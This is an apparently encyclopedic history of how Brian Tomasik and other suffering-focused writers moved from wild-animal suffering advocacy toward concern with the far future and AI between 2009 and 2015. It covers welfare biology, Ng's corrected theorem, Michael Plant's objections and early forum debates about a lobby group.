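# How suffering-focused altruists moved from wild-animal advocacy to AI strategy, 2009–2015

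## Wild animals, suffering and the far future before 2009

Between 2009 and 2015, a small group of writers who put the prevention of suffering first shifted much of their effort away from the suffering of animals in nature. By the end of the period, several were studying how advanced artificial intelligence and civilizations that spread through space might create or prevent suffering on a far larger scale. The central figure is Brian Tomasik, an American essayist born in 1987, who first published under the pen name Alan Dawrst. In 2013 he helped start the Foundational Research Institute, a think tank on long-run suffering now called the Center on Long-Term Risk. Most of the group had ties to effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and arithmetic to work out how to do the most good with their money and time.

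Tomasik recalls encountering the case for wild animals and the case for the far future within a few months of each other in 2005, four years before his best-known essay on wild animals. His recollections therefore do not fit a story in which animals came first and AI second.

### Suffering and expected value

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that prioritize reducing suffering over creating happiness. Classical utilitarians, by contrast, prefer the outcome with the greatest total happiness minus suffering, so enough happiness can make up for any amount of suffering. Negative utilitarianism, the strongest suffering-focused view, holds that only reducing suffering counts. Many positions lie in between. In *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, Vinding gives priority to beings who are, or will be, suffering extremely, which leaves open how much milder pains should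 count.

Classical utilitarians think a planet with a billion contented people and one person in unrelieved agony is much better than a lifeless planet, while negative utilitarians think it is worse. Critics regard the negative utilitarian verdict as a serious problem, since it seems to imply that an empty universe would be better than almost any inhabited one. This is one reason to hold a weaker view.

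An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A project with a one-in-a-million chance of sparing a billion animals has an expected value of 1,000 animals spared, the same as a project that is certain to spare 1,000. If the first project could spare two billion animals at the same odds, someone who always maximizes expected value would choose it over the certain one. Whether people should choose this way is one of the main disputes in this history.

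### Why some writers looked to nature

Biologists call a species r-selected if it produces very many offspring, most of which die soon after birth or hatching. The Atlantic cod is an extreme case. A large female can release several million eggs in a single spawning season. If she releases five million in her life and the cod population neither grows nor shrinks, on average two of them survive to replace her and her mate. Many of the others die as eggs, before they can feel anything, and nobody knows how much a newly hatched cod feels. But if hatchlings can suffer at all, the typical cod that can suffer is a larva that starves or gets eaten within days.

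Wild-animal suffering is the suffering of animals in nature from causes such as predation, parasites, disease, hunger and weather. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, of Monash University in Australia, made it an academic subject. In *Towards Welfare Biology*, Ng (1995) proposed a science that would study living things with respect to their welfare, by which he meant net happiness. An animal's welfare over a period is the integral of the intensity of its feelings over that time, with good feelings counted as positive and bad ones as negative. An animal that lives for three days and dies in pain has very little enjoyment to offset its suffering. Ng argued that evolutionary economics supports the common-sense view that sentient individuals that die before mating have negative welfare. In *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom*, Groff later reported an error in Ng's theorem on the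 overall balance of suffering in nature, which is separate from his claim about individuals that die before mating.

Ng's first question for the new science was which animals feel anything. A frog snaps at small moving objects and may starve among motionless insects. A goose that has begun to roll a stray egg back to her nest continues the motion after someone takes the egg away. Some biologists concluded from such cases that the animals are automata. Ng thought this premature, since much human behaviour is also hard-wired and humans are certainly conscious. He did not claim to have settled which animals are conscious. If insects and fish larvae feel pain, nature contains vastly more suffering than if only mammals and birds do.

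Ng also kept welfare biology apart from ethics. He argued that whether an animal suffers is a question of fact, and that the answer does not imply what anyone should do without a further moral premise. He favoured "extreme caution" about disturbing the biosphere, but he did not accept that the natural balance must be good because it is natural. If all species suffer enormously at that balance, it is bad by any standard that counts their welfare. In *Yew-Kwang Ng on Wild-Animal Suffering*, an interview on Tomasik's website, Essays on Reducing Suffering, he rated the paper above all his contributions to economics for its potential to reduce suffering.

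The British philosopher David Pearce went further than Ng, who had asked for research. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a manifesto he put online in 1995, Pearce argued that humanity has a duty to abolish suffering in all sentient life, including wild animals, and that biotechnology would make this possible. This position is called abolitionism. No one in 1995 could redesign the nervous systems of animals across whole ecosystems, so his plan for wild animals depended on what later generations would do with their technology.

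### Why others looked to the far future

The far future, meaning the period centuries or more ahead, may contain vastly more minds than have lived so far. In a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. He also assumed that an advanced civilization could build computers around each star that perform 10^42 operations per second, and that simulating one human mind takes about 10^17 operations per second. On these assumptions, the supercluster could support some 10^38 human minds at a time, so each century of delay in settling it would mean roughly 10^38 fewer human lives. Even without simulations, which some readers may doubt can have experiences, ten billion biological people per star would give a total of 10^23.

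Bostrom nevertheless concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a delay of ten million years would lose less than one per cent of the total, whereas extinction would lose all of it. By expected value, cutting the risk of extinction by a single percentage point is therefore worth more than avoiding a ten-million-year delay. The argument soon reached readers outside philosophy. Peter (2007) recommended the paper in *Astronomical Waste*, a short post on his stock-market blog. He summarised its lesson as a duty, on almost any ethical system that is not selfish or parochial, to direct philanthropy mainly at disasters that could end intelligent life.

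Bostrom counts every possible life as a gain, but a suffering-focused reader can accept all of his numbers without accepting that. To such a reader, 10^38 minds are first of all 10^38 beings who might suffer, so the far future still matters more than the present, but preventing extinction is no longer the obvious response. The institute that Tomasik helped to found came to hold this view. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* objects that extinction-risk work makes a future more likely without reliably improving how much suffering or happiness it contains.

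### Tomasik before 2009

Tomasik traces his altruism to a speech by Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate and Green candidate for US president, which he heard at a local college in late 2000, when he was thirteen. He told Wiblin (2012), in *Interview with Brian Tomasik*, that Nader had impressed on him how much suffering there was in the world and that young people in a rich country had the power to do something about it. On his website, Essays on Reducing Suffering, he recalled that Nader's emphasis on systemic change also turned him toward the long run from the beginning. In a 2004 journal entry, "The Trunk of the Problem", he argued for long-run over short-run altruism.

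In those years Tomasik's cause was the environment. He was president of his high school's environmental club for three years and expected to become an environmental lawyer. He preferred conservation to direct aid because he thought it would prevent more human suffering in the long run. He did not take animals into account because he believed they could not consciously suffer. *Advocacy Letters, 2001-2005* collects the letters he sent to members of Congress and other officials as a schoolboy. He notes there that some of the policies he supported would probably have increased the number of wild animals and therefore their suffering.

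Most of this changed in 2005. In the spring Tomasik looked up the word "utilitarian" and found that it described how he already reasoned about happiness and suffering. In May, essays by the philosopher Peter Singer persuaded him that animals can suffer. In July he read in a book by Bernard Rollin, another philosopher of animal ethics, that insects might be sentient. He recalls in *How I Started Writing about Wild-Animal Suffering* that he spent the next several minutes thinking about how much suffering the world would contain if they were.

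At first he kept his old policies but justified them differently. He assumed that wild habitats were good for animals, and he wrote a letter defending one. Then he began to doubt this assumption. On 17 October 2005 he wrote to Singer about insects, many of which live for a few days or weeks before what he presumed was a painful death. He asked whether a utilitarian would have to support destroying the rainforest if insects' lives contained more bad than good. Around this time he read a paper by Gaverick Matheny and Kai Chan that counted how many years of animal life different human diets add or remove. A footnote cited Ng's article and mentioned the possibility that wild animals' lives are not worth living.

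Late in the same year, Tomasik learned about astronomical scenarios of the kind Bostrom had described. He was then, in his own words, "a relatively simple-minded expected-value maximizer", and he quickly concluded that the far future dominated utilitarian calculations. He has believed something similar ever since, though his doubts grew over the following decade. The evidence for when he reached this conclusion is weaker than the evidence for when he changed his mind about habitat. The letter to Singer was written at the time, and Tomasik lists it under 2005 in the archive of his early writings. The only evidence for when he turned to the far future is his recollection in an essay whose current version mentions events of January 2015, and he does not name what he had read.

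In June 2006 he came across *The Hedonistic Imperative*, which attacks the "Disneyfied conception of Mother Nature". He says it helped him see how bad suffering is and was one of the last things that pushed him toward the view that life in the wild is on average far worse than neutral. He wrote to Pearce, who encouraged him to put his philosophical essays online and gave him a free website, first called Utilitarian Essays. One of the earliest pieces was "Why activists should consider making lots of money" (2006). Contributors to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, regard it as the first explicit case for earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate the income. Part of the reasoning was that a charity can usually find someone else to fill a vacancy, so the person who takes the job adds less than it seems.

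Tomasik spent the summer of 2006 on a mathematical analysis, by his own account overcomplicated, of which environmental policies would reduce wild-animal suffering. He used some of it in a 2007 essay, "The Predominance of Wild-Animal Suffering over Happiness: An Open Problem". Early in 2008 the Spanish philosopher Oscar Horta wrote to him about citing an essay on vegetarianism. Tomasik also mentioned the wild-animal essay, and Horta agreed that the subject was important and discussed it with friends in Spain and Latin America. In 2009 Tomasik graduated from Swarthmore College in computer science and went to work on Microsoft's search engine, following his own advice about money.

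### Values, stakes and means

Three things can change in a person like this, and they are easy to confuse. Values are what the person thinks matters for its own sake, for instance whether happiness can make up for agony. Stakes are where the person believes most suffering lies, whether on farms, in the wild or in future centuries. Means are what the person does about it, such as whom they try to persuade, what they study and where they give.

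Tomasik's values did not have to change when Singer convinced him that animals feel pain. He already wanted less suffering and now believed there was far more of it than he had thought. When he considered insects, his view of how much suffering was at stake changed again. This time his view of how to reduce it changed too, because whether protecting habitat looks good or bad depends on whether the lives inside it are worth living. Pearce's manifesto may have changed his values. In 2005 Tomasik wrote like an ordinary utilitarian who weighs happiness against suffering, and his letter to Singer is about the "net balance" of an insect's life. That balance would not matter to a strict negative utilitarian, since an insect's pleasures could not offset its pains. Tomasik does not say when he came to give suffering priority over happiness.

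His conclusion about the far future arguably changed the stakes more than any other, but for years it had little visible effect on what he did, and he went on writing about wild animals. In 2012 he told Wiblin that he still recommended donating to two groups that promote vegetarianism, more out of concern for wild animals than for the far future. He described animal suffering as the most important "current" issue, and by his figures most of it was in the wild. Some 24 billion livestock are alive at any moment and people kill at least a trillion fish a year, but wild animals outnumber domestic ones by many orders of magnitude. His actions need not contradict his conclusion about the far future, since a person can believe that most suffering lies centuries ahead and still see no better way to influence it than to make people care about animals now, or not know what else to do.

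Different evidence bears on each of the three. A discovery about the nervous systems of fish larvae could raise or lower the stakes in nature, but it could not show that happiness fails to compensate for pain. Even a good argument for negative utilitarianism would not show whether anyone today can affect what happens in other galaxies. The following sections cover all three, beginning with the stakes as Tomasik described them in 2009.

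## The 2009 case for wild animals

In July 2009 Tomasik published "The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering" on his website under the name Alan Dawrst. He argued that nature is full of intense suffering, and that wild animals outnumber farm animals by so much that animal advocates cannot ignore them.

Tomasik kept revising the essay for more than ten years, so a claim on the current page may date from well after 2009. An encyclopedia entry titled *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* lists an archived copy of the original from 8 July 2009. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *La importancia del sufrimiento de los animales salvajes*, an undated Spanish translation, is probably close to the original, because it credits Tomasik's companion articles to Dawrst and cites nothing published after 2009. It already contains most of the argument. Tomasik's *A Importância do Sofrimento de Animais Selvagens*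 is a Portuguese translation of the text of 24 June 2014. The journal *Relations* published a peer-reviewed version, Tomasik's *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* (2015), in November of that year. The current page, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* (2009), dates from 24 May 2020.

### How many animals there are

The Spanish text from the Center on Long-Term Risk has a table of very rough world animal populations, which Tomasik took from one of his companion articles. The question marks in the table are his, and he had not yet filled in the entry for fish.

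| Animals | World population |
|---|---|
| In research laboratories | 10^8 |
| Humans | 7 × 10^9 |
| Livestock | 2.4 × 10^10 |
| Land birds | 10^10 (?) |
| Land mammals | 10^11 (?) |
| Land reptiles | 10^11 to 10^12 (?) |
| Amphibians | 10^11 to 10^12 (?) |
| Insects | 10^18 to 10^19 |

He estimated that there were about as many zooplankton, the tiny drifting animals of seas and lakes, as insects. A 2014 pamphlet from Reducing Suffering gives similar but rounder figures of hundreds of billions of wild vertebrates and at least a billion billion invertebrates.

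On these numbers, wild land vertebrates outnumber livestock by between 13 and 90 to one, and insects outnumber livestock by at least 40 million to one. Nearly all of the case's scale therefore comes from animals that may not feel anything, and Tomasik dealt with this uncertainty by using expected value. If insects have a one-in-a-hundred chance of being sentient, and a sentient insect counts for a thousandth as much as a chicken, then 10^18 insects count for as much as 10^13 chickens, which is still about 400 times the number of livestock. Tomasik conceded that the argument is weaker if the intensity of a feeling depends on how much nervous tissue an animal devotes to it. It is also weaker for anyone who refuses to multiply a small chance by a huge number, because that leaves only the wild vertebrates, a large population but not an overwhelming one.

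### How they suffer and die

Tomasik described death in the wild the way campaigners describe cruelty on farms. He used the writer Christopher McGowan's account of a lioness killing a zebra. Her teeth cannot reach a major blood vessel through the zebra's thick neck, so she closes her jaws on its windpipe, and it takes five or six minutes to die. Hyenas tear pieces from a living animal, while a constricting snake can make its prey unconscious within a minute or two. Birds with salmonellosis, a bacterial infection, may shiver and waste away for up to three days. Ichneumon wasp larvae eat caterpillars alive over several weeks, though Tomasik added in later versions that nobody is sure whether the caterpillars feel it.

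Fear of predators can also do lasting harm. By June 2014, Tomasik had added an experiment in which researchers exposed mice to a cat for five minutes. The mice did worse in a maze 16 to 22 days later and were worse at recognising how objects were arranged 26 to 28 days later.

He also gave a reason why death in particular might be terrible. An animal that lives in constant agony or terror functions badly and leaves fewer offspring, so natural selection should limit how bad ordinary life gets. Once an animal is certain to die, its feelings no longer affect how many offspring it leaves, so selection does not limit how bad they get. This shows that death could be as bad as torture, but it is weak evidence that death usually is, because selection does not favour painful deaths either.

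Some researchers doubt that being hunted is as bad as it looks. According to a study summarised in Faunalytics' *Wild Animals Can Live Positive Lives*, many predators kill fairly quickly, and a natural shock response may numb an injured animal so that it can escape. Tomasik answers a similar point in a passage on the current Center on Long-Term Risk page that is absent from the 2014 and 2015 texts. He accepts that the body's own painkillers sometimes work, but notes that many prey animals go on struggling, and cites a video of a warthog that screams for about two and a half minutes as it suffocates. He adds that, by the same reasoning, brutal slaughter on farms would be nearly painless, which most animal-welfare scientists do not believe.

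The length of an animal's life matters because a long, pleasant one could make up for a bad death. Small mammals and birds that reach adulthood live one to three years at most, by Tomasik's account, and an adult horn fly lives two to four weeks. He wrote that he would rather not exist than be born an insect and die of dehydration after a few weeks. In a summary added by June 2014, he said he would give up several years of his own life to avoid an average death in the wild. He therefore thought most animals, except perhaps those that live longer than about three years, experience more suffering than happiness.

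### Surplus offspring

Most animals never reach adulthood, and this is the main reason to think that the balance in nature is bad. A female bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000 eggs in a season. If the population is stable, on average only two of her offspring survive to adulthood, as with the cod. Even if she breeds only once, more than 99.9 per cent of her offspring die before then, and the proportion is higher if she breeds in several seasons.

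Whether this means more suffering than happiness depends on how many of the young can feel anything when they die, and on how bad their deaths are compared with how good an adult's life is. With 6,000 eggs, about 3,000 young die early for each frog that grows up. If all of them can feel and an adult lives for five pleasant years, the balance is negative once an average early death is as bad as about 15 hours of adult life are good. If only one in a hundred can feel anything when it dies, there are about 30 such deaths for each survivor, and each would have to be as bad as two months of adult life are good, which is possible but much less obvious. The fraction of sentient young therefore matters about as much as the number of eggs.

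The Spanish text has no section on this question. In it, Tomasik only remarked that some species, and especially eggs that fail to hatch, may not be sentient. By November 2015, he had written one, based mainly on a 2005 European Food Safety Authority report on animals in experiments. The report's panel thought that birds, reptiles, amphibians, fish and cephalopods might need protection before hatching more than mammals do before birth. A chick moves in a coordinated way and responds to touch, sound and light three or four days before it hatches. A mammal fetus is probably not conscious until it starts to breathe air.

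Frogs are a harder case. Most amphibian and fish larvae are poorly developed when they hatch but develop quickly, and the panel recommended protecting them once they can feed independently. A bullfrog that dies in the egg, or in its first days as a tadpole, would not count. Many fish can feed independently early. A female striped bass produces nearly half a million eggs, and the young begin to hunt small crustaceans a few days after hatching.

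Tomasik also cited experiments in which researchers imitated a predator's attack on skink eggs. The embryos hatched within seconds and sprinted 40 centimetres on average. He took this as a sign that there may be pain before birth. The response shows that the embryos detect a threat, but a reflex could produce it without any feeling. The panel also had no direct measure of experience and was deciding where to be cautious. In 2015 Tomasik concluded that a "nontrivial fraction" of the young may well be conscious when they die, but nobody has the actual figure that the bullfrog example requires.

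### Ng's theorem and its correction

In all versions of the essay, Tomasik cited Ng's 1995 paper on welfare biology, in which Ng derived mathematically that the surplus of offspring leads to more suffering than enjoyment.

Ng supposed that animals evolved feelings because feelings motivate them, and that producing feelings uses resources such as energy. Animals that succeed in surviving and mating enjoy it, and those that fail suffer. The wider the gap between the two, the harder an animal tries, and evolution should produce that gap with as few resources as possible. Ng assumed that each extra unit of resources produces less extra feeling than the one before (a concave function), and that enjoyment and suffering of the same intensity use the same amount. From these assumptions he concluded that total suffering exceeds total enjoyment.

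Groff and Ng published a correction in 2019, which found that either suffering or enjoyment can predominate. As a simplified example, suppose that one animal in a brood succeeds and 100 fail. Maintaining the gap between enjoyment and suffering takes the fewest resources if the successful animal's enjoyment is intense and each failing animal's suffering is mild, because 100 animals suffer for every one that succeeds. How much milder the suffering is depends on how steeply the required resources rise with intensity.

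| Cost of a feeling of intensity x | Enjoyment of the successful animal, relative to each failure's suffering | Total suffering, relative to total enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| x^1.5 | 10,000 times | one hundredth |
| x^2 | 100 times | equal |
| x^3 | 10 times | 10 times |

All three cost functions meet Ng's two conditions, yet they give opposite answers. Tomasik notes on the current Center on Long-Term Risk page that the conclusion that suffering predominates needs a stronger starting premise. Nobody has measured these costs in animals, so there is little basis for choosing one function over another.

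The correction weakened Tomasik's case less than it might seem. After it appeared, he said that he had always considered the model at most an extremely weak argument, and that friends he showed it to in 2006 had thought it too speculative. The bullfrog example does not use the model. But the corrected model raises a doubt about that example. If almost all the young fail, evolution may have made the suffering from each failure less intense, so more deaths would not mean proportionally more suffering. Tomasik had accepted something similar by 2015, when he wrote that short-lived animals might suffer less from a given injury because they have less to lose by taking risks.

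Others stated the argument more strongly than he did. Horta (2015), in *The Problem of Evil in Nature*, called the predominance of suffering and other harms an "unavoidable consequence" of evolution where resources are scarce. He based this on the number of animals that die in pain soon after birth. The number is not in dispute, but his claim also depends on those deaths being bad enough to outweigh the enjoyment of the survivors.

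### Plant's objections

The philosopher Michael Plant wrote the most detailed criticism of this conclusion in reply to the 2015 version. He thought that Tomasik had not shown that wild animals have bad lives on balance, and that probably nobody could, though he did not claim that their lives are good.

Plant's first example was a zebra, which can live for 25 years and takes about six minutes to die. If the rest of its life is pleasant on average, its death outweighs that pleasure only if each minute of dying is over two million times as bad as an average minute of its life is good. For an animal that lives just over a year and takes an hour to die, the ratio is about 10,000. Plant found it hard to believe that dying is so much more intense than anything else. Whether a zebra's life is good therefore depends mostly on its ordinary days, which include eating, mating and time with the herd,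 but also hunger and watching for lions.

This is a good argument about zebras, but it does not apply to most of the animals in the surplus-offspring argument. A tadpole that lives for three days and takes an hour to die has only 71 other hours of life to set against its death. Plant anticipated this and accused Tomasik of a bait and switch, in which his vivid examples came from large animals with few offspring, which plausibly can suffer a great deal, while his numbers came from insects and small fish, which may feel little or nothing. Plant suggested that a species with thousands of young can survive with them running "on autopilot", whereas an animal with few young needs feelings to keep it out of danger. Tomasik objected that r-selected species differ a great deal from one another. Plant agreed, and said this made either answer harder to establish.

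He also pointed out that Tomasik had counted the pain of the prey but not the pleasure of the predator, which may last for hours and be shared by several lions. Finally, he rejected Tomasik's habit of asking himself whether he would want to be the animal. Many people would not want to be rock stars, but this does not show that rock stars are miserable. Tomasik had seen part of this problem in the earliest version, where he warned that people imagine a winter night without a coat and forget that animals have fur. But he thought the bias also runs the other way, because readers who are warm and have recently eaten tend to picture songbirds and gazelles when they think of nature.

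The most serious difficulty for Plant was measurement. People who disagree about which of two containers holds more water can weigh them, but they have no similar way to settle whether a zebra's fear outweighs its pleasure in eating, even if they know all the biology. Comparing a zebra's experiences with a wasp's is harder still.

In *Is There More Suffering Than Happiness in Nature? A Reply to Michael Plant*, Tomasik wrote that he does not believe there is an objective fact about how intense an experience is or how pains compare with pleasures. Someone could count the neurons that fire in parts of the brain associated with pleasure and with pain, but choosing that measure over another would be a moral choice. This view also blurs the line between classical and negative utilitarians, since a negative utilitarian may be using a measure on which suffering is far more intense than most people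 assume.

Plant answered that this undermined the original argument, because if there is no fact about how pleasure compares with pain, Tomasik cannot claim as fact that nature contains more pain. In the discussion that followed, Plant proposed starting from people's reports of how good or bad they feel. Tomasik asked what score to give a person who would not accept one second of torture for any amount of happiness.

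Plant is right about the 2015 article, in which Tomasik wrote that suffering prevails over happiness as though this were an ordinary biological finding. The reply treats it as a judgement that depends partly on values. Much of the case still holds because, as Plant noted, most ethical views favour relieving suffering where people can easily do so, whatever the overall balance. The balance matters for arguing that fewer wild animals should exist, but only to people who think happiness can compensate for suffering.

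### Would interference do more harm than good?

Peter Singer, whose essays had convinced Tomasik that animals can suffer, thought people should leave wildlife alone. In 1973 he answered a letter in the *New York Review of Books* about whether people should stop lions from eating gazelles. Judging from humanity's past attempts to mould nature, he thought interference would be more likely to increase animal suffering than reduce it. Lions play a role in their habitat, and nobody could be sure what would happen in the long run if people stopped them from killing gazelles. In 2001 the philosopher Jennifer Everett argued that predators remove harmful genes from the prey population, which may be good for the ecosystem and so, indirectly, for the animals in it.

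Tomasik's answer became firmer over time. In the Spanish text from the Center on Long-Term Risk, he called these points valid and agreed that advocates should probably not spend resources removing predators from healthy ecosystems. By 2015, he was replying that most past interventions were not meant to help wild animals, and that many had probably reduced suffering anyway by destroying habitat. The first half of this reply is fair, since draining marshes for farmland shows little about what a careful attempt to help animals would achieve. The second half assumes that most of the animals were better off not existing, which Plant disputes.

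His other answer was that leaving nature alone is no longer an option. He quoted the economist Tyler Cowen, who observed that humans already affect predators and their prey by changing water levels, fertilising soils and influencing the climate. The question is then which kind of interference is better. Farming, cities and pollution change the number and species of animals. If an invasive species has shorter lives and more surplus young than the native one it replaces, total suffering may rise. If the reverse is true, it may fall.

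Pesticides were his main example. If chemists could make insecticides act faster or less painfully, enormous numbers of insects would have slightly easier deaths, whether or not spraying is a good thing overall. (Every version that gives a figure for pesticide use puts it at three billion tons a year. This would be over 400 kilograms per person and is probably a slip for three billion kilograms.)

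Tomasik cited one attempt to calculate how a policy would affect wild animals' total welfare. Matthew Clarke and Ng had analysed the Australian government's decision to cull starving kangaroos at an overcrowded army base. Tomasik admitted that their analysis was crude, but thought it showed that welfare economics and population ecology could together produce non-trivial results.

He wrote that in some or even many cases, the most humane option may be to prevent wild animals from existing. He thought this idea should be familiar to consequentialist vegetarians, who already hold that a broiler chicken would be better off unborn than crowded for 45 days and then slaughtered. In later versions he added that many people value wilderness, and that people trying to reduce suffering should avoid making enemies of them.

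Given how little anyone knew, he wanted research to come before intervention. He listed questions about which animals are sentient, how often they feel hunger, fear or contentment, how the balance differs between species and ecosystems, and whether future technology could help. He hoped wearable devices might one day record the brain activity that accompanies pleasure and pain. This is a sensible response to Singer's warning if research can answer his questions. It can answer some of them, such as how often an animal goes hungry. But if Plant is right about measurement, research may not be able to establish the overall balance of pleasure and pain, which determines whether removing a habitat helps or harms. Philosophers have continued to defend Singer's side, for instance in *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable*.

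Some people object on principle that humans owe good treatment only to the animals they use or live with. Tomasik replied that someone who cares about suffering itself, and not just about whether they caused it, has no reason to exclude wild animals.

### Persuading people now for the sake of later centuries

Tomasik asked advocates to persuade other people to care about wild animals rather than to change ecosystems, mainly for the sake of the future. In both the Spanish text and the current page, he wrote that the suffering in nature today is tragic but small next to the good or harm that humanity's technologically advanced descendants could do. He argued that the top priority should be to make sure they use their intelligence to prevent wild-animal suffering, not multiply it.

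In the Spanish text, Tomasik had three dangers in mind. The first was terraforming, or giving another planet, such as Mars, conditions like those on Earth. The second was directed panspermia, a proposal to send probes into the galaxy to seed other planets with living material. The third was that an extremely advanced civilization might create new universes in a laboratory, if the laws of physics allow it. These universes could reproduce something like Earth's wildlife without end. He granted that creating universes was far beyond current science.

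He also saw a possible benefit, since humans might one day send robotic probes to help sentient aliens. If intelligence rarely evolves, most of these aliens are probably like the smallest and shortest-lived animals on Earth.

Tomasik argued that persuading more people to care about wild animals would speed up research into their welfare and humane technology, and would make future generations more cautious about creating new ecosystems. He suggested that advocates post on animal-rights forums, write to philosophers and scientists for their opinions, raise the subject at meetings, and write papers with ecologists so that the work would not be purely philosophical. He also said he would welcome an organization devoted to the issue.

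He recognised that this could backfire. Meat-eaters often use the cruelty of nature to ridicule vegetarianism, and people who hear that concern for animals extends even to mice and minnows might stop caring about farm animals too. In the Spanish text he thought the risk worth taking, because setting back an animal movement that never got beyond farms, laboratories and pets would be no great loss by comparison. By 2015 he was more careful and advised starting with receptive audiences, such as philosophers, animal activists, scientists and transhumanists (people who favour using technology to enhance human beings). He thought a message against spreading wild-animal suffering to space might even suit a wider public, because it would not interfere with anyone's daily life.

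Tomasik already thought the stakes lay mostly in the far future, but he still relied on the methods of animal advocacy. His argument is weakest in connecting the two, because he gave no evidence that attitudes he helped to spread in 2009 would last long enough to influence people who can terraform planets. If they do not, the essay still supports research on present-day animals but loses its main reason for outreach.

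### How the essay changed, and when AI entered it

Between 2009 and 2015 Tomasik became more confident that suffering predominates in nature. In the Spanish text he wrote that it was not obvious whether wild animals generally have lives worth living, and that the question was too important to leave to philosophers. In the summary he had added by 2014, he said he believed that most do not. In the 2015 article he concluded that suffering predominates and answered several objections, including that animals in misery would kill themselves. He replied that most animals do not understand death, that evolution gives them a will to live regardless of how they feel, and that hens in battery cages do not kill themselves either. Plant thought the objection irrelevant because most animals would find suicide difficult. On the current page Tomasik calls his belief "somewhat controversial" and reports the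 correction to Ng's theorem.

In the Spanish text, Tomasik mentions AI as a cause only once. He is hopeful about it, listing it with nanotechnology as a field whose general progress might help people solve the problem of wild-animal suffering. By November 2015, his article no longer included that remark but had three others about AI.

The first concerns sentient simulations, computer simulations detailed enough that the beings in them have experiences. Scientists already run simple models of natural selection. Tomasik expected programmers to eventually add AI, so that the simulated animals would feel it when others injured or killed them. By June 2014, simulations had replaced laboratory universes in the opening summary.

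Tomasik also warned that faster progress in AI and neuroscience might hasten other risks of suffering. He thought it might be better to delay very powerful technologies until people had the institutions and wisdom to control them.

In the third remark, about conservation, Tomasik wrote that some environmental protection, especially limiting climate change, might matter to the far future because it would make compromise more likely among the great powers that develop artificial general intelligence (AI with the broad abilities of a human mind). Someone who thinks wild habitats contain mostly misery would usually have reason to oppose protecting them, but Tomasik was prepared to support some protection because of how it might affect governments' handling of AI.

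## Attempts to act on wild-animal suffering, 2010–2014

Tomasik had written that he would welcome an organization devoted to wild animals, and within a year of his 2009 essay one of his readers proposed one. In *Lobby group for wild animal suffering?*, posted on 2 March to Felicifia, a web forum for utilitarians, spindoctor (2010) asked whether anyone had discussed a group that would press for awareness and eventually for action. spindoctor was an Australian vegetarian who had come to see wild-animal suffering as one of the key questions in ethics after reading only "a couple pages" by Alan Dawrst.

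### A lobby group and a pamphlet

spindoctor guessed that fewer than 100 people held this view, perhaps fewer than 50, and wanted 1,000 who were committed to spreading it. Television gave some reason to think that many more might agree. In the BBC series *Life*, Komodo dragons wound a cow and wait for days while the infection weakens her, and the cameraman later spoke of his guilt at not stepping in. Another BBC cameraman, on *Planet Earth*, broke the rule against intervening and rescued a penguin from a hole in the snow.

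A forum member, Arepo, pointed out that spindoctor had chosen only animals that people find appealing. Few nature lovers care about spiders, and many admire predators. Large interventions in nature also have unpredictable effects. Removing predators, for example, can lead to a population boom followed by famine and disease. Arepo's most basic objection was that the right policy depends on whether wild lives are good or bad on balance. People who think they are bad might want to wipe out most non-human life once humanity can do without it, while those who think they are good might want to spread more of it through the universe. Arepo leaned towards the first view but found its conclusion hard to accept.

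Gee Joe, a vegan from Spain, feared that talk of rescuing gazelles might invite ridicule and damage the animal movement, just as Singer's critics use his remarks on infanticide to dismiss what he says about poverty and farming. Gee Joe preferred to put farm animals first, because giving up meat has an immediate effect.

spindoctor replied that success for veganism would not automatically lead people to wild animals. Future generations might go on helping the animals in human hands while leaving the rest alone as part of pristine nature. The group could begin as a website and be open about the fact that it was working for the future. Arepo thought the idea would survive without such a group, because it follows from utilitarianism. Tomasik joined the thread in April, sided with spindoctor and offered to collaborate. He thought people on a utilitarian forum easily forget how unusual their views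 are, and over the next months he posted comments from vegan and animal-rights forums to prove it. Most of the commenters wanted people to leave nature alone.

In May, Tomasik (2010) asked the forum, in *Pamphlet on wild-animal suffering*, to comment on a draft leaflet that he was thinking of handing out at his local mall. Jason Kilwala advised him to play down insects, guessing that about one person in 10,000 in rich countries took their welfare seriously. Kilwala also reported that Tomasik's sister had cited Tomasik's concern for insects as evidence that he was crazy. Another member, Jesper Östman, suggested first persuading people to care about larger wild animals, then gradually extending their concern to smaller ones. Tomasik was reluctant, because he did not much care about the issue unless readers came to care about insects and other small, numerous animals. He thought projects such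 as flipper bands for penguins were no more cost-effective than ordinary work for farm animals, and probably far less so.

David Pearce thought the draft too pessimistic. It recommended research "rather than policing nature", but Pearce wanted people to police nature, beginning with elephants. An elephant goes through about six sets of molars in its life and slowly starves when the last set wears down. Lions or scavengers may then eat it alive. Pearce proposed giving elephants dentures, which a zoo elephant in Thailand had recently received, and contraceptive implants to keep their numbers within what the reserves could feed. He guessed this would cost $2 billion a year for Africa's 500,000 elephants, or $4,000 each. Tomasik answered that even if concern is proportional to brain size, which he doubted, those elephants count for only as much as about 2.5 million humans.

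This stemmed from a disagreement about whether small pains add up. Pearce held that no number of pinpricks amounts to agony, and compared the difference to the change from water to steam. Pablo Stafforini objected that enough pains slightly milder than an agony would surely be worse than that agony. Enough pains slightly milder again would be worse than those, and so on, until some enormous number of pinpricks is worse than the agony. Pearce admitted that he had no adequate answer. Kilwala and others doubted that every step holds, since there may be a point at which a person in pain wants only for it to stop, even if that means dying. If they are right, a quintillion mildly uncomfortable insects do not outweigh one starving elephant, and Tomasik's numbers matter much less. Pearce's own examples were krill and copepods, which are small, very numerous marine crustaceans, and he conceded that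 someone would have to show that their worst experiences are only pinpricks.

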